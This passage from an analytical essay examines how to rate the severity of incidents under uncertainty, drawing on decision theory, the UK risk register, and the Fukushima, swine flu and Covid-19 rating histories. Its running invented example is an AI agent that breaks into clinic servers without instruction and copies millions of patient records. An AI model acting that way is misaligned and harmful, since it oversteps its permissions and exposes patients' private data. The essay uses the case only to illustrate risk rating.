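Anyone who rates a live AI incident by its worst case has to make the same choice about whether to take planned interventions into account. If the agent in the invented case is still running, the worst outcome could be Level 4 without intervention, but it may be much milder if the hosting firm is about to change its passwords. The first rating is more useful for deciding whether to act, and the second for telling the public what to expect. Two raters who don't state which one they mean can disagree without noticing why.

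### What the government changed

The UK Government (2025) replied to the Inquiry in January 2025. It agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario and pointed out that its guidance already required departments to generate several. It promised to refer to the variations more prominently and state the underlying assumptions more explicitly. But it kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for building general response capabilities.

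In July 2025, the UK Government (2025) announced a review of the NSRA method, to begin late that year. It had also started work with the Academy on a pilot of a different approach, which considers both the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office reported that the review was considering multiple scenarios for each risk, with changes to follow from 2027. It also reported that pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, whereas the earlier scenario was based on influenza.

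The 2026 register still presents a reasonable worst case for each risk, two years after the Inquiry recommended moving away from relying on single scenarios. Using a single scenario is defensible when planning stockpiles and emergency staffing, because planners have to choose a specific number, but officials rating a live incident can give a range.

### Where AI fits

The UK government's guide to the 2026 register treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are also chronic risks. The 1-to-5 impact scale is for acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method, so AI as such has no reasonable worst case and no place on the grid.

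AI enters the acute risks indirectly, because owners must give evidence, each time they update an entry, of how chronic risks such as AI appear in the event or make it worse. The guide's example is cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and easier for less skilled attackers. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the 2026 edition, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Another is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, caused by a fault at the security company CrowdStrike.

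None of the new risks the guide describes, or of those it lists as most significant, is an emergency caused by an AI system itself. The closest entries are cyber attacks and digital failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the likelihood of a digital outage at 1% to over 25%, and its impact at moderate to catastrophic. Each range covers three of the five steps on its scale, although the guide's summary grid shows every risk at a single point.

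An AI agent that breaks into a server without being told to would also be awkward to classify. If officials treated it as a cyber attack, they would estimate its likelihood over two years, and under the older test for inclusion they would consider whether a perpetrator had the intent and capability. The invented case involves a configuration mistake and a capable program, but no such perpetrator. If officials treated it as an accident, they would estimate its likelihood over five years, even though AI capabilities can change within months.

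## What decision theory says about rating too low or too high

The British definition of a reasonable worst case gives no numerical minimum for how probable an outcome must be to count. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can be used to calculate one from the consequences of rating a severe incident too low and a mild incident too high.

### The threshold formula

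Take an incident that is either mild or severe, and a rater who has to choose a low or a high rating before finding out which. Let U be the cost of rating a severe incident too low and O the cost of rating a mild one too high. If the probability of severity is *p*, a low rating has an expected cost of *p* × U and a high rating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × O. The high rating is cheaper on average when:

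*p > O / (O + U)*

If U is 20 times O, for example, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The staff in the invented clinic case put the chance of Level 4 at 10%, so they should choose Level 4. A rater who insists on 95% certainty acts as though O were 19 times U, or as though one false alarm did as much damage as 19 missed severe incidents. Few people would defend that ratio for exposed medical records.

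Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces a simpler version of the formula to Anders Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings. In this cost–loss model, someone can pay C for protection or risk losing L if bad weather comes, and should pay when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Richardson also gives a general version, with a separate cost for each combination of action and outcome, which reduces to O/(O + U). In that version, U includes only the loss that acting would have prevented. If the agent had copied every record before anyone could respond, those copies would not count towards U.

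The few studies of real weather decisions that Richardson lists found low ratios of cost to loss: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for fuelling aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At these ratios, it is worth acting on a probability far below 50%, which gives some support for a low cut-off when precautions are cheap. But frost and ice recur every year, so growers and road authorities can estimate their costs from experience, while people rating a new kind of AI incident cannot.

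On a scale with more than two levels, the formula applies separately at each boundary. A single cut-off for the whole scale is right only if the ratio of O to U is the same at every boundary.

### Rare events and hidden values

The formula needs the probability of severity after the rater has seen the evidence, and people often overestimate it when severe incidents are rare. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe an equivalent rule from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for picking out electronic signals from noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived it in 1954. In terms of O and U, evidence justifies a high rating if:

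*(probability of this evidence if severe) / (probability of this evidence if mild) > (odds against severity) × O / U*

If one incident in 100 is severe and U is 20 times O, the right-hand side is 99/20, or about 5, so the rater needs evidence about five times as likely to come from a severe incident as from a mild one. With rarer events, even very good evidence is not enough. Swets and colleagues cite a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of other bags. By one estimate, it would have produced five million false alarms for every bomb it found.

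Any threshold implies a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, whether or not the rater has made one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because the evidence they should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses signal detection theory to work out which values would justify a given threshold. It applies this method to the scientific convention of allowing a 5% chance of a false positive. For a fairly accurate test, the convention is optimal only if the odds against the hypothesis, multiplied by the harm of a false positive relative to that of a miss, equal 3.63. The convention can therefore imply opposite priorities, depending on how many of the hypotheses that scientists test are true. If half are true, a false positive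 must be 3.6 times as harmful as a miss for the convention to be optimal. If only one in 100 is true, a miss must be about 27 times as harmful as a false positive.

Kaivanto and Steel add that the implied values need not be anyone's actual motive. A company that demands near-certainty before using Level 4 may do so out of habit or fear of lawsuits. The calculation is still useful because it shows what the company would have to believe for its rule to make sense.

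Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Weather data give this some support. Richardson examined a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead and found it worthless to users whose cost–loss ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply a different threshold. The clinic's staff could likewise announce "a 10% chance of Level 4". But if they must also announce a level, someone still has to choose a cut-off.

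### What a late rating costs

U depends heavily on whether the harm is still growing. Harm that doubles every week is 16 times as large after a four-week delay, so an agent that has exposed 100,000 records when staff first notice it will have exposed 1.6 million four weeks later, well past the Level 4 threshold in the invented scale. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, harm growing at that rate rises a level about every 3.3 weeks.

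The length of the lag therefore affects the threshold. Suppose a high rating would stop the growth at once, and a false alarm would do as much harm as the incident has done so far. If a low rating would delay the response by four weeks, U is 15 times O and the threshold is 1/16, or 6.25%. If the delay would be one week, U equals O and the threshold is 50%. A company that can reliably correct a low rating quickly has less reason to start with a high one.

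Research on animal disease also suggests that early action matters when harm spreads. *Simulating the Spread of Foot-and-Mouth Disease in Densely Populated Areas* cites work by H. Yoon that compared several ways to control an outbreak and found that starting control sooner after the disease arrived had the greatest effect on the epidemic's size. Starting five days earlier led to shorter epidemics and far fewer infected farms.

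Waiting does less damage when the harm has stopped growing. If the agent copied everything on Monday afternoon and staff then switched it off, investigators will find the same number of copied records on Friday as they would have on Monday. U then includes only the lost chance to act in the meantime, such as by warning patients about fraud. If acting sooner was worth half as much as avoiding a false alarm, the threshold is 67%, and a 10% chance of severity is far below it.

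A very serious incident can therefore be less urgent than a smaller one that is still spreading. But raters may not know which kind they have. In the clinic's case, they can't tell how much the agent took or whether it was still taking more, because logs are missing.

### What inflated ratings cost

Suppose a company receives 1,000 incident reports, of which 10 are severe. Its rule gives a high rating to all 10, but also to a fifth of the other 990. Only 4.8% of the 208 high ratings are then for severe incidents.

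Whether that is acceptable depends on the ratio of U to O. If U is 20 times O, the 198 false alarms cause a loss of 198 × O and catching the 10 severe incidents prevents a loss of 200 × O, so the rule is barely better than giving every incident a low rating. If U is only 10 times O, the company would do better without the rule.

The company could reduce the false alarms by raising its threshold, but it would probably miss some severe incidents. Swets and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with breast cancer screening. Lowering the threshold from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer might find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but it would raise false positives from 20 to 50 in every 100 healthy women. Better evidence avoids this trade-off. If the company could distinguish mild incidents from severe ones well enough to rate only 5% of the mild ones high, it would still catch all 10 severe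 incidents and would have about 60 high ratings, 17% of them correct.

False alarms have been a similar problem in aircraft cockpits. Swets and colleagues report that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. They also report that US aviation authorities once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners to be shut down because they distracted pilots and controllers. Buyers of warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms. An instruction to "never miss a severe incident" has the same flaw of leaving out false alarms.

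Information theory offers another way to measure inflation, which is to count the bits of information a reader gets from each rating. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If raters use all five levels of a scale equally often, each rating carries 2.32 bits. If they give 90% of incidents the top level and spread the rest evenly over the other four, each rating carries only 0.67 bits on average.

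A scale with 90% of its ratings at the bottom also carries 0.67 bits, so a low figure doesn't prove that ratings are inflated. If most incidents are mild, most ratings should be low. High ratings are then uncommon, so they stand out when people most need to notice them. When 90% of ratings are at the top, readers learn very little from seeing another one.

### How uncertainty separates the two rules

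When raters know little, the confirmed-evidence rule and the worst-case rule can give very different levels. The table uses illustrative numbers to show this, modeling the uncertain harm with a lognormal distribution. The logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve, so the median estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median estimate is 10 units, and the log-standard deviation (using natural logarithms) measures how uncertain it is.

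| Log-standard deviation | 95th percentile | Levels above the median | 99th percentile | Levels above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 0.4 | 32 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 268 | 1.4 | about 1,050 | 2.0 |

Because the levels are tenfold steps, the gap in levels is the log-standard deviation multiplied by 0.71 for the 95th percentile, or by 1.01 for the 99th. With a deviation of 2, using the 99th percentile instead of the 95th raises the rating by more than half a level.

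The confirmed-evidence rule usually gives a rating below the median. If it requires 95% certainty that the harm is at least as large as the rating, it gives the 5th percentile, which is 1.4 levels below the median when the log-standard deviation is 2. The confirmed-evidence and worst-case ratings are then almost three levels apart. When the log-standard deviation is 0.5, they are about 0.7 levels apart, so the choice between the rules hardly matters.

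Even someone with no special concern for worst cases has a reason to rate above the median. With a deviation of 2, a few very bad outcomes raise the average harm to about 74 units, which is 0.9 levels above the median. With a deviation of 0.5, the average is only 11 units.

The two rules also lead to predictable revisions. A rater who uses the 95th percentile should expect the final figure to be lower 19 times in 20, and a rater who demands 95% certainty should expect it to be higher just as often. A median estimate is equally likely to be revised up or down, so the IAEA's "best judgement" is a good choice for raters who want to avoid revising mostly in one direction. But it doesn't account for one mistake being worse than the other.

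### Rating the worst case without probabilities

Raters may have no good estimate of *p*. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Two decision rules don't require probabilities. Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret looks at how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

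The rules can disagree if a response prevents little harm. In this invented example, the response to a high rating prevents only a fifth of the harm from a severe incident.

| Rating | Cost if the incident is mild | Cost if it is severe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 100 |
| High | 30 | 80 |

Maximin selects the high rating because its worst possible loss is 80, compared with 100 for the low rating. Minimax regret selects the low rating because its greatest possible regret is 20, compared with 30 for the high rating. Minimising expected loss requires a high rating only if the incident is more than 60% likely to be severe, because overrating adds 30 to the loss (O) and underrating adds 20 (U).

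Maximin does badly here because it counts 80 units of harm that nobody could have prevented. Minimax regret leaves those units out but would choose the low rating even if the incident were 90% likely to be severe. With only two ratings, it always gives the same result as an expected-loss calculation that sets *p* at 50%. A rater who uses it is in effect treating the outcomes as equally likely, which Sunstein considers arbitrary when the only reason is that nobody knows their probabilities.

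Maximin is better justified when three conditions hold, which Sunstein takes from the philosopher John Rawls: probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable, people care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner used the same conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, which calls for precautions against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. The clinic case fits these conditions poorly, because the staff have an estimate of 10% and three million patients would gain something from not being frightened for no reason. The conditions fit better if an unfamiliar AI system could cause many deaths and the precaution is to pause it for a day.

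The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* argues that the precautionary principle rules out every course of action, including doing nothing. A high rating can also have a catastrophic worst case. If it led the hosting firm to shut down 41 clinic servers, doctors might treat patients without seeing their records. Defenders of precaution can reply that maximin still gives an answer when one worst case is clearly worse than the other, but raters would have to examine the worst consequences of their own response as carefully as those of the incident.

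Like the reasonable worst case, maximin needs a way to exclude far-fetched outcomes. Gardiner considers only "realistic" ones, and the philosopher Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls a similar limit an "anti-paranoia requirement". Deciding which outcomes are realistic seems to require at least rough probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid. A disagreement about what is realistic may also decide the whole rating.

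A rough range is often enough to avoid the problem. Sunstein describes breakeven analysis for cases where the upper and lower bounds are known. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can adopt it without knowing the probabilities in between. Likewise, if the clinic's staff could say only that the chance of Level 4 was between 6% and 30%, the whole range would be above a 4.8% threshold. They would need a better estimate only if the range included the threshold.

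### Giving bad outcomes more weight

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains that worst-case reasoning can rest on either of two attitudes. People who dislike vague probabilities may act as if the unfavourable ones were correct. Others may know the probabilities and still give bad outcomes extra weight.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes giving extra weight to worse outcomes as an alternative to a strong precautionary principle, which critics call vague, poorly justified and based only on the worst case. A cautious person might weight the best outcome by the square of its probability, so that a 90% chance counts as 81%, and give the remaining weight to worse outcomes. In the rating example where U is 20 times O, this lowers the threshold considerably, from 4.8% to about 2.5%. A high rating still needs some probability to support it, and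 the harm from false alarms still counts.

Buchak also argues that people choosing for others without knowing their attitude to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. That would favour the lower threshold when a company rates an incident affecting strangers. But she points out that attitudes to risk matter less in repeated choices, because good and bad luck tend to even out. A company that rates hundreds of similar incidents a year can mostly rely on expected loss. The case for extra caution is stronger for a rare incident that could do more damage than all the others combined.

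### When it pays to wait

Waiting is worthwhile if the information it brings could change the decision and is worth more than the harm the delay causes. Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment quasi-option value, an idea the OECD credits to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974).

The idea can support either rating, depending on which mistake is harder to reverse. The company has a reason to delay a public Level 4 announcement, because it is hard to take back, but also a reason to change the passwords immediately, because copied medical records are impossible to recover. It could order the password changes that night and put off the announcement.

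Suppose the staff would choose a high rating if they had to decide now, but could wait a day with a low one. There is a chance *s* that new evidence will settle the question by then. If it does not, they will choose the high rating anyway. Let *w* be the extra harm that the delay causes if the incident is severe. Waiting has the lower expected cost when:

*p × w < s × (1 − p) × O*

With a 10% chance that the incident is severe and a 50% chance of recovering decisive logs, waiting is better if the extra harm from delay in a severe incident is less than 4.5 times the harm from a false alarm. A day's delay may easily meet that condition if the agent is switched off and the records are already gone, but it may not if the agent is still running. Waiting is never better if *s*, the chance of recovering decisive logs, is zero, so "we are waiting for more information" is a good reason only if someone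 expects to get some.

Waiting can be the better choice even when harm is growing. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, simulated a disease spreading among 1,000 farms, where officials could vaccinate only once and vaccinating a farm cost 80% as much as losing it to infection. Vaccinating after 40 days gave the lowest average cost. By then some outbreaks had died out, and in the others officials knew more about how fast the disease spread, so they could better choose how many farms to vaccinate. Either reason alone was enough to justify a delay. The best time was day 28 when the researchers removed the first reason by looking only at outbreaks that lasted at least 50 days, and day 30 when they instead removed the second by assuming that officials already knew how fast the disease spread.

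Those results depend on an expensive response that officials can use only once. Changing a password takes little effort and can be repeated, so there is much less reason to wait. Averages can also hide differences that appear in only a few cases. *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs* compared fixed disease controls with controls that officials adjusted during an outbreak. In its simulations, the choice of strategy made a visible difference only in the largest 2.5% of outbreaks. Similarly, a company could wait on dozens of incidents without regretting it and still have the wrong policy for a severe one.

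The calculation is hardest when it would be most useful. Sunstein notes that regulators who delay because they lack information usually also lack the information to estimate the harm from delay. Someone rating an ongoing incident can at least ask whether the harm is still growing and when the next evidence is due.

### When people stop heeding high ratings

So far, O has covered only the immediate loss from a false alarm. If false alarms make people less likely to act on the next high rating, O should include the resulting future loss too. Suppose U is again 20 times O, and each false alarm makes people five percentage points less likely to respond to the next severe incident. The expected future loss is 5% of U, which equals the original O. Including it doubles O and raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%, so the clinic's 10% estimate now only just justifies Level 4.

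Roulston and Smith work through Aesop's fable in the same way in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They estimate that six villagers lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, when they run to help, and that a wolf would take three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his warnings might be false. But the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false alarms, so the rule fails in practice even though it is correct in theory.

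The paper then adds a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning, and assumes that it rises with the warning threshold. In the simplest version, the compliance rate equals the threshold, so people act on 30% of warnings if the threshold is 30%. The paper also assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common. If protection is very cheap compared with the possible loss, the best threshold is then about 58%, whereas the ordinary cost–loss model would put it close to zero. Britain's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings, and imperfect compliance might explain why.

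This is a serious argument against low cut-offs, but the 58% figure rests on an invented link between thresholds and behaviour. The benefit of a higher threshold also shrinks when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith find that choosing the best threshold then reduces expected costs by less than 5%. This may well apply to severe AI incidents, because raters will seldom be confident about them early on.

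The effect also depends on who receives the rating. The public can ignore a Level 4 announcement, but an on-call engineer has to respond to a Level 4 page. It can therefore make sense to use a lower threshold for alerting the engineer than for warning the public about the same incident.

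## Case histories: Fukushima in 2011, influenza in 2009 and Covid-19 in 2020

Thresholds are useful only if someone can estimate the chance that an incident is severe, and officials in an emergency may have very little evidence for that estimate. Japan's nuclear regulator rated the Fukushima accident by what it could confirm had already happened. British officials used reasonable worst cases for swine flu in 2009 and for Covid-19 in 2020. People still discuss all three cases partly because the official numbers or the response to them went wrong, so readers can learn more from them about how each rule fails than about how often it does.

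### Fukushima: a release rated weeks later

An earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011, and reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost their cooling. On 18 March, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), gave the damaged reactors a provisional rating of INES Level 5 (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*). It rated Unit 4, where the spent fuel pool had lost coolant, Level 3.

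On 12 April NISA raised the rating to a provisional Level 7, which only Chernobyl had received before. According to NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, the new rating treated units 1, 2 and 3 as one event, whereas previously each had its own Level 5 rating.

NISA changed Fukushima's rating because it had new data on radiation released in the first days of the crisis, according to KUNC's *Fukushima vs Chernobyl still not equal* (2011). The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) explained in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) that conditions at the plant had not changed and that radiation nearby was gradually falling.

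Two official bodies had estimated the release, and their figures appear in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a statement by METI, the ministry that included NISA.

| Terabecquerels (TBq) | NISA | Nuclear Safety Commission | Chernobyl, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
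| Caesium-137 as iodine equivalent (× 40) | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total iodine equivalent | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA estimated the release from an analysis of the state of the reactors, and the commission estimated it from radiation measurements. Their iodine figures are close, but the commission's caesium figure is twice NISA's. The disagreement didn't affect the rating, because both totals are far above the threshold for Level 7, about 50,000 TBq. If NISA's total had come equally from the three reactors, each would have released more than 120,000 TBq, enough for Level 7 on its own, so combining them doesn't explain the higher rating.

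The Level 7 rating came 32 days after the earthquake, which is the longest the lag could have been. If the release had passed the threshold of 50,000 TBq by 18 March, as the reports of large early releases suggest, the lag was at least 25 days. A news report reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair describes a preliminary calculation by the commission that the plant was at one point releasing up to 10,000 TBq an hour. If that figure was in iodine equivalent, five hours at the peak rate would have been enough to reach the threshold.

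On 18 March, NISA could rate the accident no higher than Level 5 on core damage alone, and a higher rating required an estimate of the release. A rough estimate would have been enough, since NISA's eventual estimate was more than seven times the Level 7 threshold. But it is unclear whether NISA could have produced even a rough one in the first week. On 12 April the IAEA (2011) was still reporting only "early signs of recovery" in functions such as electrical power and instrumentation.

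This is the same kind of failure as in the invented clinic case, where the agent copied the records on Monday and nobody could prove it until Friday. Avoiding it would not have required forecasting, because the harm had already happened but the evidence for it was missing.

Several reactors had lost their cooling and had damaged cores, so a rater using the worst-case rule would probably have announced Level 7 within days, which would have been correct. During the Three Mile Island accident, a rater using the same rule could easily have announced Level 6 or 7, but the containment held and the event rates Level 5. NISA could also have said "at least Level 5" on 18 March to warn people that the rating might rise.

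### What the lag at Fukushima cost

The late rating probably did little damage to the emergency response. When NISA announced Level 7, the authorities already had a 20 km exclusion zone and were asking people between 20 and 30 km from the plant to stay indoors, according to Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011). The IAEA expects protective actions of this kind at Level 7, and officials had taken them while the rating was still Level 5.

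The lag may still have caused harm. Kyodo also reported radiation of nearly 50 millisieverts in the ring where residents were staying indoors. Some people in or beyond that ring may have used the official rating to decide whether to leave, and Level 5 would have understated how much radioactive material had already escaped.

The harm to public understanding is easier to see. Merrifield (2011), in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*, wrote that the announcement increased international concern about the accident's severity and whether it could get worse. Many readers evidently thought the announcement described new events in April, when it corrected the assessment of events in March. AESJ published its explanation because it expected people to misunderstand the change.

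People also had to make sense of Fukushima having the same rating as Chernobyl. METI's statement repeated that the release was about 10% of Chernobyl's, a difference that INES ratings could not show. An earlier Level 7 rating would have raised the same problem, but people would not have faced the comparison a month into the crisis, when conditions were beginning to improve.

### How officials reached 65,000 deaths from swine flu

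In 2009 British officials had the opposite problem, a planning figure that was far too high. The UK confirmed its first two cases of H1N1 swine flu on 27 April. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine's (2010) independent review of the response, reports that on 29 June SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, urgently asked its modellers for figures for new planning assumptions. Officials published the assumptions on 16 July and revised them on 3 September and 22 October.

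The number of deaths comes from a short calculation:

*Deaths = population × share who fall ill × share of those who die*

Avian Flu Network's *ECDC posts the UK planning assumptions for pandemic flu* (2009) lists the July inputs. Planners were to assume that 30% of people would fall ill, a share known as the clinical attack rate. Of those, 0.1% to 0.2% would die, but officials could not exclude a fatality rate of up to 0.35%. Walsh (2009), in *Time for concern, not panic*, a post by the BBC's medical correspondent, gives 3,100 deaths for a 5% attack rate and 0.1% fatality, which implies a population of 62 million. The full set of combinations is then:

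| Share who fall ill | Deaths if 0.1% of them die | Deaths if 0.2% die | Deaths if 0.35% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 6,200 | 10,850 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 12,400 | 21,700 |
| 30% | 18,600 | 37,200 | 65,100 |

The widely reported figure of 65,000 is in the bottom right corner, where both inputs are at their worst. Some of the people Hine interviewed objected to this method because the chance of every input being at its worst "becomes vanishingly small". If the two inputs were independent and each had a 10% chance of being that bad, the chance of both would be 1%. With a third such input, it would be 0.1%.

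The inputs may well have been independent. A British planning document on pandemic flu, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), says there is no known association between how easily a flu virus spreads and how severe it is. It concludes that a virus could both spread easily and be severe, causing a pandemic significantly worse than the reasonable worst case. That combination is possible, but it is much less likely than either of its parts.

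A company could make the same mistake with an AI incident. In the clinic case, staff might assume that the agent entered every server, copied every record and passed the records to criminals. Each assumption could be reasonable on its own, but all three together might be too unlikely to count as a reasonable worst case.

### From 65,000 to 457

Officials quickly lowered the worst case as evidence came in. In September, they kept the 30% attack rate but cut the fatality rate to 0.1%, according to HSJ, a magazine for health managers. The UK government (2009) then cut the worst-case attack rate to 12% for the rest of the flu season.

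| Planning assumptions | Worst-case attack rate | Worst-case fatality rate | Implied deaths | Deaths recorded around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 50% | 2.5% | 750,000 | None |
| 16 July 2009 | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 | 10 (6 July) |
| 3 September 2009 | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 60 (21 August) |
| 22 October 2009 | 12% | 0.1% if unchanged | 7,400 | 137 (29 October) |

By 18 March 2010, the UK had recorded 457 deaths. The July worst case was 142 times that number, and the September one was 42 times. Official counts usually miss some flu deaths, but even if the true toll was five times as high, the July figure was still 28 times the toll.

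Both inputs, the attack rate and the fatality rate, were too high. Williams (2010) gives a total of 800,000 people ill, or 1.3% of the population, which means that 0.057% of those who fell ill died. On those figures, the attack rate was 23 times too high and the fatality rate six times too high. Donaldson (2009) estimated a lower fatality rate in England up to early November, 26 deaths per 100,000 cases (range 11 to 66). At that rate, 457 deaths would mean about 1.8 million cases, so the attack rate would have been about 11 times too high and the fatality rate 13 times too high.

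The split is still uncertain, which helps explain why the early estimates were so poor. Many infected people had no symptoms, and Hine found that surveillance did not pick them up. Modellers could count deaths but had no reliable number of cases to divide them by. If mild cases are missing, the fatality rate looks too high. It can also look too low, because some patients who will die are still alive when the rate is calculated. Researchers warned of errors in both directions the day before the July figures came out (Imperial College London, *Flu mortality formula is potentially misleading, say scientists*, 2009).

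The confirmed-evidence rule would also have given a poor estimate of the final toll. The ten deaths recorded in early July were about a forty-sixth of the total. On a scale with tenfold steps, a rating based on those deaths would have been 1.7 levels below the final one, and a rating based on 65,000 would have been 2.2 levels above it. By early September the gaps had narrowed to about 0.9 and 1.6 levels. A rater who wanted to avoid large revisions would have done better with an intermediate estimate, such as the 6,200 deaths that Walsh's figures give for a 10% attack rate and a 0.1% fatality rate, though that was still more than ten times too high.

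### How a planning figure became a prediction

Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, took great care to explain to reporters that the figures were for planning, not predictions, according to Hine. Some journalists reported them as planning figures, but many people still got the impression that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths.

Walsh expected this on the day of the briefing, writing that journalists who are given a range tend to choose the extremes and that headline writers would use the biggest number. Specialists could make the same mistake. In September, CIDRAP's *H1N1 FLU BREAKING NEWS* (2009), from a university centre for infectious disease research, said the government had "predicted" 65,000 deaths "in a worst-case-scenario".

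Hine thought the name "reasonable worst case" was part of the problem because it suggests a fairly likely outcome, when it usually describes an unlikely one. The people she asked generally agreed that the term was unhelpful, and she recommended that health departments reconsider it.

Hine's more useful criticism was that officials never publicly used the modellers' forecasts of the second wave, which were very accurate once the first wave had provided enough data. Officials were still concentrating on the planning assumptions, so the public heard the worst case and not the best estimate, although the government had both. She recommended publishing forecasts at regular intervals, partly so that no single set of figures would be big news.

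Key people had doubts about the planning assumptions at the time, but Hine found that nobody, including the expert advisers, seemed to have argued persuasively for alternative scenarios.

### What the swine flu worst case cost

Britain's spending on swine flu cannot all be blamed on the 65,000 figure. According to Williams, Hine put the total public cost at £1.2 billion, but £654.75 million of it had gone on preparations, including vaccine deals and stockpiles of antiviral drugs. The Department of Health's *Independent Review of the Swine Flu Response* records that ministers agreed to buy enough vaccine for the whole population on 17 June, a month before the 65,000 figure came out.

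The older worst case of 750,000 deaths probably mattered more, because it shaped the plan officials were following when the virus arrived. Several people told Hine that it was hard to switch from a plan for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. Some thought that measures such as tracing contacts and giving them preventive drugs had gone on too long. Those measures required skilled staff to do tasks such as meeting direct flights from Mexico, when they could have done more useful work elsewhere.

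The costs depended partly on how easily officials could change their plans. One vaccine manufacturer, Baxter, accepted a break clause in its contract, but another, GSK, refused.

Hine nevertheless judged the response "proportionate and effective", and the health department argued that the extra preparations had already helped the NHS cope with winter pressures. Unlike Hine, the department was assessing its own work. In 2009, the inflated figure seems to have harmed public understanding more than it harmed the response.

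Hine also said that, early in an emergency, ministers could respond to the most likely outcome instead of planning for the worst case, then watch events closely and change course if necessary. She did not say that this was always better, but she wanted ministers to choose between the two approaches deliberately, because people who lack information tend to assume the worst without deciding to. Responding to the most likely outcome and watching closely would have worked well for swine flu, but it would have been much riskier for Covid-19.

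### A high worst case that governments did not act on

The early worst case for Covid-19 assumed that up to 80% of the UK population, about 54 million people, would be infected. At the 0.7% infection fatality rate that government modellers used later in 2020, that would mean roughly 375,000 deaths, not counting any extra deaths caused by hospitals running out of beds.

All four UK governments knew about this scenario but "failed to take the necessary steps", according to *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, a statement by Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, on its report of 20 November 2025. She called February 2020 "a lost month" and summarised the response as "too little, too late".

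Hallett cited evidence that starting the first lockdown a week earlier than 23 March would have led to 48% fewer deaths in England in the first wave (up to 1 July), or about 23,000 fewer. This implies that the week's delay nearly doubled deaths, which is consistent with exponential growth. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on a reconstruction of what would have happened.

Neither rating rule could have fixed this alone. The governments had a very high worst-case estimate but did not treat it as a reason to hurry. Hallett's explanation was that they had relied partly on misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared, rather than that ministers remembered 2009, when the feared deaths did not occur. The governments also had no plan for a mandatory lockdown, so the worst case was not linked to any action that officials could simply start.

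A severity level for AI incidents could fail in the same way. If a company's staff rate an incident at Level 4 on Monday night but nobody has agreed what Level 4 requires, the hosting firm may be no more likely to change its passwords than at Level 2.

Hallett acknowledged that ministers worked under extreme pressure and at first had neither the data nor a full understanding of the epidemic. But she argued that the warning signs were visible once scientists realised that China had many more serious cases than it was officially reporting and that the virus had spread abroad. By then the worst case was a realistic prospect.

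### The worst case that infections overtook

By summer 2020 officials had much better data, and they wrote a new worst case for the autumn and winter. SPI-M-O's *Update on planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020), dated 29 July, explains how. SPI-M-O was the group of modellers advising SAGE. The Cabinet Office commissioned the scenario and specified its main stages:

- New infections double once by the end of August and again in the first half of September.
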